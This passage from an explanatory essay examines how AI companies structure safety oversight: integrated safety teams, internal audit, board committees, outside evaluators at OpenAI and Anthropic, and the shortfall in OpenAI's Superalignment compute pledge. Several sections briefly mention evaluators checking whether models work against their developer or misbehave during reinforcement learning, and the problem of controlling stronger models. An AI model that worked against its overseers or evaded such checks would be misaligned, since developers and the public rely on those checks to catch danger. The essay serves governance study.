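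Spreading the work out can also leave nobody with a view of the whole. The Next Web raises this worry about OpenAI's decision to give biological and cyber risks separate owners. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and deceiving people might pass both reviews and still be dangerous. OpenAI says the separate leads all answer to its head of safety, which should help if she has the time and authority to combine their findings.

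Supporters have a good reply to the self-review objection. A company doesn't have to integrate all of its safety work into development. Researchers can work with the developers from the first day, while testers who had no part in building the model examine the finished version and a different group approves it. The filter's designer, for example, would explain how it works, and someone else would decide whether it works well enough. This keeps most of the benefit of early involvement, because it is the researchers who can change a model during training.

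Under this split, the testers would again arrive late and depend on other people for information, although colleagues in development could tell them where to look. The larger difficulty is that OpenAI's reorganisation doesn't clearly follow this design. It put the safety teams in general under Glaese, including the head of safety to whom the leads for dangerous capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group still makes a separate recommendation, but its independence depends on who sits on it and whom they work for. The reply is therefore a much stronger defence of integration in principle than of what OpenAI did.

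### What the view predicts

If integration works as its supporters say, company records should show design changes that safety staff asked for during training. Testers should also find serious faults earlier, and fewer of them in the last weeks before launch.

Fewer late objections would not be enough to show that models had become safer, since a team that had stopped complaining would also raise fewer. Outside testers could help to distinguish the two. Suppose a separate safety team filed ten objections per launch, and outsiders then found four serious flaws it had missed. After integration, the team files three. If outsiders now find only one serious flaw that the team missed, the developers have probably built a safer model. If they find eight, the team has probably become quieter or less observant. One launch would prove little, since models and outsiders' access to them vary, but the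 pattern over five or six launches would be informative.

Integrated staff should also still win some formal objections. The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the need for one. Supporters can already point to the company's slowdown in August 2026, which came after it had integrated its safety teams, although OpenAI has not said who decided to slow down. If safety staff inside development pressed for the slowdown, that would be better evidence for integration than anything in Chen's memo.

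## The view that companies can build independent oversight

If safety researchers work alongside the developers, someone else has to check the result, and that person must be able to deliver bad news without losing their budget, bonus or job. Some people think a company can give its own employees this protection. They accept that scrutiny weakens when the people checking depend on the company, but they think this dependence comes from reporting lines, budgets and pay, which the company can change. They also point out that employees can examine things that would be reckless to share outside the company, such as the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that training produces, which anyone could use to run a copy).

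### The three lines model

Proposals for independent oversight within AI companies usually start from the "three lines" model, which banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett has argued for applying it to AI companies.

The people who build and release the model are the first line. They are responsible for its risks, so they have to find out how well it can hack, build the safeguards and keep the risks within the company's limits. Safety researchers who work in development are also part of the first line, however worried they are about the model.

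The second line is a separate risk function, which sets the limits before the results come in and then challenges the developers' account of those results. If the developers report that the model failed at 95 of 100 attacks, the risk staff ask how hard the developers tried to make it succeed, and may repeat some of the tests. The head of the risk function is normally an executive who can take a disagreement to the chief executive.

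Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check that the developers ran the tests before the launch, that nobody changed the limit after seeing the results, and that the risk function's objections reached the person who decided whether the model was safe enough. The auditors don't make that decision themselves. They report to the board, so the chief executive can't edit their findings.

The oversight model rests on the assumption that these groups will go wrong in different ways. Developers want to launch. The risk function wants to keep its limits in place, but it deals with the developers every week and may come to share their views. Auditors visit occasionally and have no launch of their own to protect, but they know the least about the AI model.

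In a bank, different people normally make decisions and challenge them. AI companies separate these jobs less clearly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works much like a risk function, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs with those who make decisions or those who challenge them.

### What internal auditors would do

Schuett was among the first to argue that internal auditors could catch organisational risks that tests of a model miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes how this could work in practice. Auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are any good. They could examine the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, including who can override a decision to hold back a release.

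Governance audits are the cheapest kind of audit because they rely mostly on interviews and documents. They are also the most relevant to whether a safety team has softened its scrutiny, because an auditor with full access could read the early drafts and compute requests that outsiders almost never see.

However, good paperwork can hide bad practice. The paper's example is Equifax, the American credit agency that lost customer data to hackers in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only the policies might have been reassured.

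The paper favours a chief audit executive who works for the company and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The specialists would add expertise and credibility, while the most sensitive material could stay with the company's own auditors. Auditors who come from a safety team would need a cooling-off period before examining their former colleagues' work.

Audits have trouble keeping up with AI releases. Auditors in most industries look at high-risk areas about once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives weaker assurance. Schuett has raised the same problem, and adds that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that it is hard to keep auditors independent in a fast-moving company that its founder still runs.

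### The levers of independence

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Oxford legal researcher Caputo (2024) proposes protecting internal critics at OpenAI, the people who test and review its models, with safeguards similar to those of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for a specific cause. The bank funds itself with interest from government securities, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money.

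A company has several levers of this kind, and they guard against different things.

The reporting line determines who judges a reviewer's work. If the head of testing answers to the head of research, any blunt report she writes goes to the person who decides on her promotion. Having her answer to the board, or to an executive who isn't responsible for launches, reduces implicit dependence. It also restores the separate voice that a team loses through integration. But she still needs help from the developers, who may be slower to help someone from another part of the company.

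A protected budget works best against an explicit bargain, because management can't trade compute it doesn't control. It would also let the team lead in the earlier example raise all ten of her concerns.

Caputo suggests a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. Testers also need chips in the company's own data centres, where the unreleased model is. It matters whether they are guaranteed a fixed number of chips or a share of the total. A team with 1,000 of a company's 50,000 chips has 2%. If the company grows to 200,000 chips and the team still has 1,000, its share falls to 0.5%, even though nobody has cut its budget.

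Auditors, testers and reviewers also shouldn't earn more when a model launches on time. Ending launch bonuses removes one source of implicit dependence, but many AI company employees also own shares in their employer. A tester with $2 million in shares could lose a lot of money if her report alarms investors. The company could pay her entirely in cash, but then she might earn far less than her colleagues, and good testers would be harder to hire. Changing her pay also wouldn't stop her from admiring the people whose work she checks, which is the influence that Kwak worried about in bank regulators.

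Protection from dismissal guards against selection by management. If the chief executive needs the board's approval both to remove the head of testing and to appoint her successor, he can't easily replace a critic with an ally. Caputo found neither safeguard in OpenAI's 2024 rules for its Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appointed the members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. But job protection can't retain people who want to leave. It also has to cover the team itself, because a company can dissolve a team without firing anyone.

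Direct access to the board prevents management from quietly withholding a reviewer's objections. The reviewer needs to speak to directors in her own words and without executives in the room. Regular meetings are better than a right to request them, since asking for a private meeting with the board looks like an accusation.

The authority to stop a launch is the only protection that prevents management from openly overruling a reviewer. On its own, though, it could make capture worse. Management has little reason to win over a reviewer who can only give advice, but if she can delay a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it has a strong reason to appoint someone agreeable and keep her happy. She therefore needs the other protections more than an adviser does. One compromise would be to let her pause a launch for two weeks, during which only the board could overrule her.

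Caputo acknowledges that all this would slow companies down and use resources that could have gone into delivering the benefits of AI. He thinks these drawbacks come with regulation, and that AI companies would need some outside regulation anyway.

A more serious problem than the cost is that a company can usually revoke the job protection it gives its reviewers, whereas a president can't rewrite the law that protects the Federal Reserve. A company's safeguards are therefore much stronger if someone outside management has to agree to any change.

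### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's main internal check above management is a committee of directors. When the board set it up in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). That September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body without Altman. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

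In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised into a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a business, OpenAI Group. The committee belongs to the Foundation but oversees safety at both. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have contested the restructuring, attached conditions to it. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, and on safety questions the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. Because OpenAI made these commitments to the attorneys general, it can't drop them as easily as it could a paragraph in its own safety framework.

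Paul Christiano joined the committee, which Kolter still chaired, in September 2026. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI's non-profit and its business, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a full member of the Foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the business's board.

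On paper, then, OpenAI has stop authority at the top, and state officials have a say in whether it stays there. The protections are weaker lower down. Under the company's safety framework, its leaders can make a decision without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and the board can reverse that decision only if it knows about it.

### Arrangements at other companies

Anthropic's strongest protection is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which sits above the board. The Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They can choose and remove a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Executives can't dismiss a trustee for being difficult, and trustees don't profit from model launches.

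The trust has two limits as a protection for safety staff. Its main power is over who sits on the board, which is a slow way to influence a launch a week away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement, although the required majority rises as the trust gains power. A reviewer who wants to stop a particular model still has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

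Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three oversight bodies, the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. In version 3.0, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the company replaced all three names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is supposed to object, or to whom, though the councils may well be working exactly as before. A safety researcher who felt ignored would also have less basis for holding the company to account.

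Meta is an ordinary for-profit company, and its safety framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Meta told the institute that it was working on a way for staff to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for releasing models, they could receive complaints about their own decision to rush a launch.

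xAI registered as a benefit corporation in 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society as well as making money, and dropped that status in May 2024. The rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The institute's reviewers found that its framework didn't establish who makes decisions about safety, or any body to advise on them, audit them or oversee them.

### What Europe's code requires

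The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that AI companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, signatories must decide who is responsible for each part of managing severe risks, including checking whether the company's risk management works and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that internal auditors could do this checking, though signatories are free to use someone else.

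The same commitment requires signatories to give the responsible people suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and requires that the people who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias. The resource requirement comes close to a written right to compute, but the code doesn't set an amount. The company therefore decides, at least initially, how much is suitable, and a testing team that thinks it has too few chips would have to argue for more with the managers who allocated them.

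### How the published ratings compare

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks from 0% (no mention of a practice) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it subjects its framework to independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only procedure.

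A company can score zero and still have internal auditors. Meta scored zero, but internal audit is standard at listed companies like Meta, so its safety framework probably doesn't give the auditors a role.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, assessed nine companies. It collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, sent the companies a survey, which only five answered, and asked a panel of seven academics and governance experts to award grades. The reviewers graded the areas they knew about and weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

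| Company | Risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | All risk governance | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 16% | F |

The percentages come from Stelling and colleagues and the grades from the Future of Life Institute. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second among these five companies. They disagree about xAI, which has a slightly higher percentage than Google DeepMind but a much worse grade. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for written promises, and xAI had promised to protect whistleblowers. The institute's panel also considered legal structure and past conduct.

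Neither rating is much evidence of whether a safety team can be blunt without being penalized. Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so Anthropic's B may reflect its complaints procedure more than any protection for its testers' budget. Anthropic's percentages are also out of date, because they describe a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

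There is also a possible conflict of interest. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, received the second-highest governance score of the twelve companies, 38%. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped write G42's framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

Their most useful finding for this view is that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each governance criterion would get 75%, while the median company gets 20%. That gap is wider than in any other area they assessed. They suggest that this is because other industries worked out risk committees, risk officers and internal audit long ago, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything. But they note that a company with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, since it is under less pressure to act on them.

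### Whether directors can find out what they need to know

In most of these arrangements the final check is a board, which knows mainly what other people tell it. Caputo made this objection to OpenAI's structure in 2024. The directors were supposed to be a check on the chief executive, but they relied for information on groups whose members he controlled. If the testers found a danger and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. OpenAI's own description of its Safety and Security Committee raises the same concern, because the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests.

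A company's internal oversight can fail without anyone lying. Suppose a worrying result has to pass from a tester to her manager, then to the Safety Advisory Group, then to the company's leaders and finally to the directors. At each of these four steps, one worrying result in five is left out because it seems minor or uncertain. Out of 100 such results, about 41 reach the board. The directors may think they are seeing nearly everything, and everyone below them may think they have been quite open.

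An internal auditor gives results a second way to reach the board. If auditors independently find half of the 59 that went missing, the board hears about roughly 70 of the original 100, a large improvement for a small team. But the real figure would probably be lower, because the results managers least want to pass on are also likely to be the hardest for an auditor to find.

Directors who understand the subject can also learn more from a briefing. Christiano and Kolter, both AI researchers, are more likely than a typical director to notice that a test was too easy or that somebody left out an obvious experiment. OpenAI has promised that the committee will have regular contact with its safety and security teams. That contact helps most if the directors choose whom to talk to, because executives would probably choose employees they trust.

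Even directors who know that something is wrong may be unable to act. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it, a complaint about its dependence on management for information. He was back within days, and most of those directors lost their seats. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but the company needed him more than he needed the board. A safety team that reports to the board is only as secure as the directors are, so it matters a good deal whether staff and investors would back them in a dispute with the chief executive.

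## The view that only outsiders can provide the check

Every protection that a company gives its safety staff ultimately depends on people the company employs, pays or can replace. People who hold this view doubt that any such protection will last if the staff raise an objection that would be very expensive to accept. Williams and Scurrell call developers' evaluation of their own systems "structurally incapable of ensuring safety".

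One argument for using outsiders is that the people who attack a company's models to find faults are mostly adult technical professionals, and they test for the failures they can imagine. A message that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like friendly conversation to a child. This is a good reason to involve different people, but the company could hire child psychologists itself. The argument that the check must be external therefore depends mainly on whether outsiders have better incentives.

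### Evaluators and supervisors

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while this can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for it if they fail to act. By this standard, the outsiders who now examine AI companies don't have control, however good their reports are, because they can only warn, audit or publish.

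So they distinguish an evaluator, who inspects and reports, from a supervisor, who can also order the company to stop. Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model when it announced its plan for outside evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work:

1. Independent funding. The bank doesn't pay the supervisor, so it can't stop paying one whose decisions it dislikes.
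2. A known ladder of escalation. A question comes first, then a warning, then an order, and everyone knows the next step before they need it.
3. Power to act. The supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital.

For AI, they propose a supervisory team inside each company. An independent body would pay the team from a pool that every participating company pays into. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the last step, someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop the company from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox.

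The independent body doesn't exist yet. Companies would join by contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. A company that accepted these stops alone would also fall behind its rivals, so they suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. They think lasting supervision will need legislation. For now they ask only that companies publish things like who can stop what, and who can overrule them. (Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the proposal.)

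A supervisor with strong powers may still not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's safety claims against confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

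The scheme has rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a separate body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues look to insurers and government buyers, among others, to make companies accept audits. The scheme is easier to introduce than a supervisor who can stop a launch, but a company could read a damning audit and launch anyway unless a customer, insurer or regulator objected. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and could expect more of it if the scheme were adopted.

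### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

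Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Later in September, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord doesn't explain how the reviews should work. Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers: broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation. A legislature could go further and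 make outside audits compulsory, as in Illinois's SB 315.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

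### What OpenAI's assessors may do

The four groups OpenAI announced in November have quite different jobs. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training has encouraged models to work against the company, and whether anyone would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

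Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

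Contact with staff is also limited. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said outsiders need to interview employees because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

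OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce controls its own report, apart from redactions, but can't publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap if companies start keeping their best models to themselves. Both groups can at least say publicly when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

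As far as the announcements show, none of the four can stop a training run or a launch. Transluce comes closest, because its unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. This gives the directors a source of information that the chief executive doesn't manage, which Caputo thought OpenAI's board lacked.

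But thezvi observes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could evaluate the models well and never learn that a manager had pressed a tester to soften a report.

### Two investigations by METR

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this view because the investigators, METR and Redwood Research, were outsiders with strong reputations. OpenAI first offered them two days on site. They eventually had six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

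Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that there were three investigators. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

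OpenAI redacted confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

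This is an almost pure case of implicit dependence, since nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for a milder report. The evidence is also much better than for most internal teams, which rarely describe publicly how they worded a report. It is unclear from the admission how much the wording mattered, and the investigators wanted to protect future inquiries, not themselves.

METR had much more time at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the analysis. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a slower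 pace.

METR published that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the project was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

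METR was also willing to disagree with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee with the same view could have told a manager, but METR could publish it, although readers had to take much of METR's evidence on trust.

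### How outsiders come to depend on a company

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A simple model shows why that could affect even an evaluator who cares only about safety.

Suppose that after each visit a company has an 80% chance of inviting a mild evaluator back, but only a 50% chance of inviting a blunt one. The mild evaluator can expect five visits in total and the blunt one two. Being blunt then does more good overall only if each blunt visit achieves more than two and a half times as much as a mild one. If it achieves only twice as much, an evaluator who wants to improve safety should be mild.

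In one respect, outsiders are in a weaker position than employees. A company that fires a safety researcher will probably have to explain itself to journalists and the researcher's colleagues. If it doesn't invite an outside evaluator back, few people may notice.

Money and careers can have the same effect. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the evaluators in demand are small groups, mostly non-profits, and that it is unclear who will fund their new work. Some evaluators could also become very rich by joining the companies they examine. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but other small firms in its position might want to keep such an offer open. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that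 people with the skills to supervise an AI company have often worked for one or will do so later.

Outsiders also know less and arrive later, so they need insiders to tell them where to look. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, an employee who knows of a problem may now hesitate to mention it to an outside evaluator.

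### What would make outsiders more independent

With pooled or public funding, outside evaluators would no longer depend on developers for fees, but they would still depend on them for access. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic and still had to accept the redactions. The companies that pay into a pool might also all prefer a lenient supervisor, so the body that runs the pool would need to set the contributions itself. Stigler would have expected the industry to try to influence that body too.

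If a third party assigned evaluators at random, a company couldn't choose a friendly one or drop a blunt one. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment with payment from a central pool. AI, though, has few qualified groups, and they specialise in different things. Random assignment would also move evaluators between competitors, which the companies worry about. One measure under discussion in the talks Reuters reported would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

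A legal right of access would do the most to protect a blunt evaluator. With that right, both evaluators in the example above would make the same number of visits, so the blunt one would do more good. But bank supervisors already have such rights, and the bank examiner Kwak describes still told an executive, "I'm one of you." Years of working inside an AI company could also lead an evaluator to identify with the company, even if it neither pays nor chooses the evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, which would at least make a long run of leniency visible.

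Even a completely independent evaluator could miss the danger, because independence does not improve the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations about how a model behaves outside the settings in which people test it.

### Why inside and outside checks need each other

An outside supervisor with secure funding and the power to stop a launch would still have to know when to stop one. If a company replaced its safety staff with outsiders, the outsiders would have nobody to ask except the people who want to launch.

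Safety staff would gain from the arrangement too. The team lead who kept quiet about seven of her ten concerns because each objection reduced her compute could take those seven to a supervisor. That works only if management can't find out and punish her. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision confidential, so that a junior employee can object safely. Under OpenAI's current terms for Apollo, by contrast, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the assessors without the company knowing about it.

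Outsiders can also check whether the internal process works. Transluce will start by judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests. The two organizations intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce might then learn what happens when a tester reports bad results shortly before a launch.

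## Whether safety teams get the compute they are promised

People who suspect safety teams of trading scrutiny for compute assume that the teams get the compute. In the best-documented case, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a great deal of compute and, by most accounts, gave it very little.

### The pledge

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research. They would then need vast amounts of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

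The subheading of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) mentions the new team and then promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". In the body, however, OpenAI spreads the compute over four years and dedicates it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many other teams to contribute.

Many readers missed these qualifications. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it hadn't yet ordered. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

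### What the team received

Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told him that the team got far less than 20% through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's requests for comment.

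The team produced some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute prevented its more ambitious projects.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In reply, Altman and Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

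In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. In it, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

The quality of the chips matters because a team with slower chips gets a smaller share of the computing power than of the chips. If a team has 200 of a company's 10,000 chips, and each is a third as fast as the others, it has 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power. The New Yorker's sources may already have allowed for this, in which case the old chips don't make the shortfall worse than reported.

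Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained to Murati about the compute, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic.

These accounts agree well, but they can't be counted as ten independent sources, because nearly all the sources are anonymous and some of the people who spoke to the New Yorker may also have spoken to Kahn. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. People close to one team also know more about its refused requests than about how badly other teams needed the same chips. The other teams' needs could affect whether the refusals were reasonable, but they wouldn't explain how a 20% share came to be reported as 2%.

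### What OpenAI says about it

OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for work that made money. It also disputes that the compute it promised was for one team. In 2024 it told a group of US senators that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant this for safety work across the company and was still keeping the commitment.

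The original announcement partly supports this defence, since OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute. But in its answer to the senators, OpenAI also widened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In the announcement, it had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer and preventing their misuse. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a scammer is safety work, but it isn't research on how to control a system far more intelligent than people. If OpenAI counts such filters towards the 20%, the pledge becomes much easier to keep.

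The defence also doesn't rebut the main complaint, because OpenAI could have been spending 20% of its July 2023 compute on safety somewhere in the company while the team it called its chief research bet did not have enough.

### Whether the wording explains the shortfall

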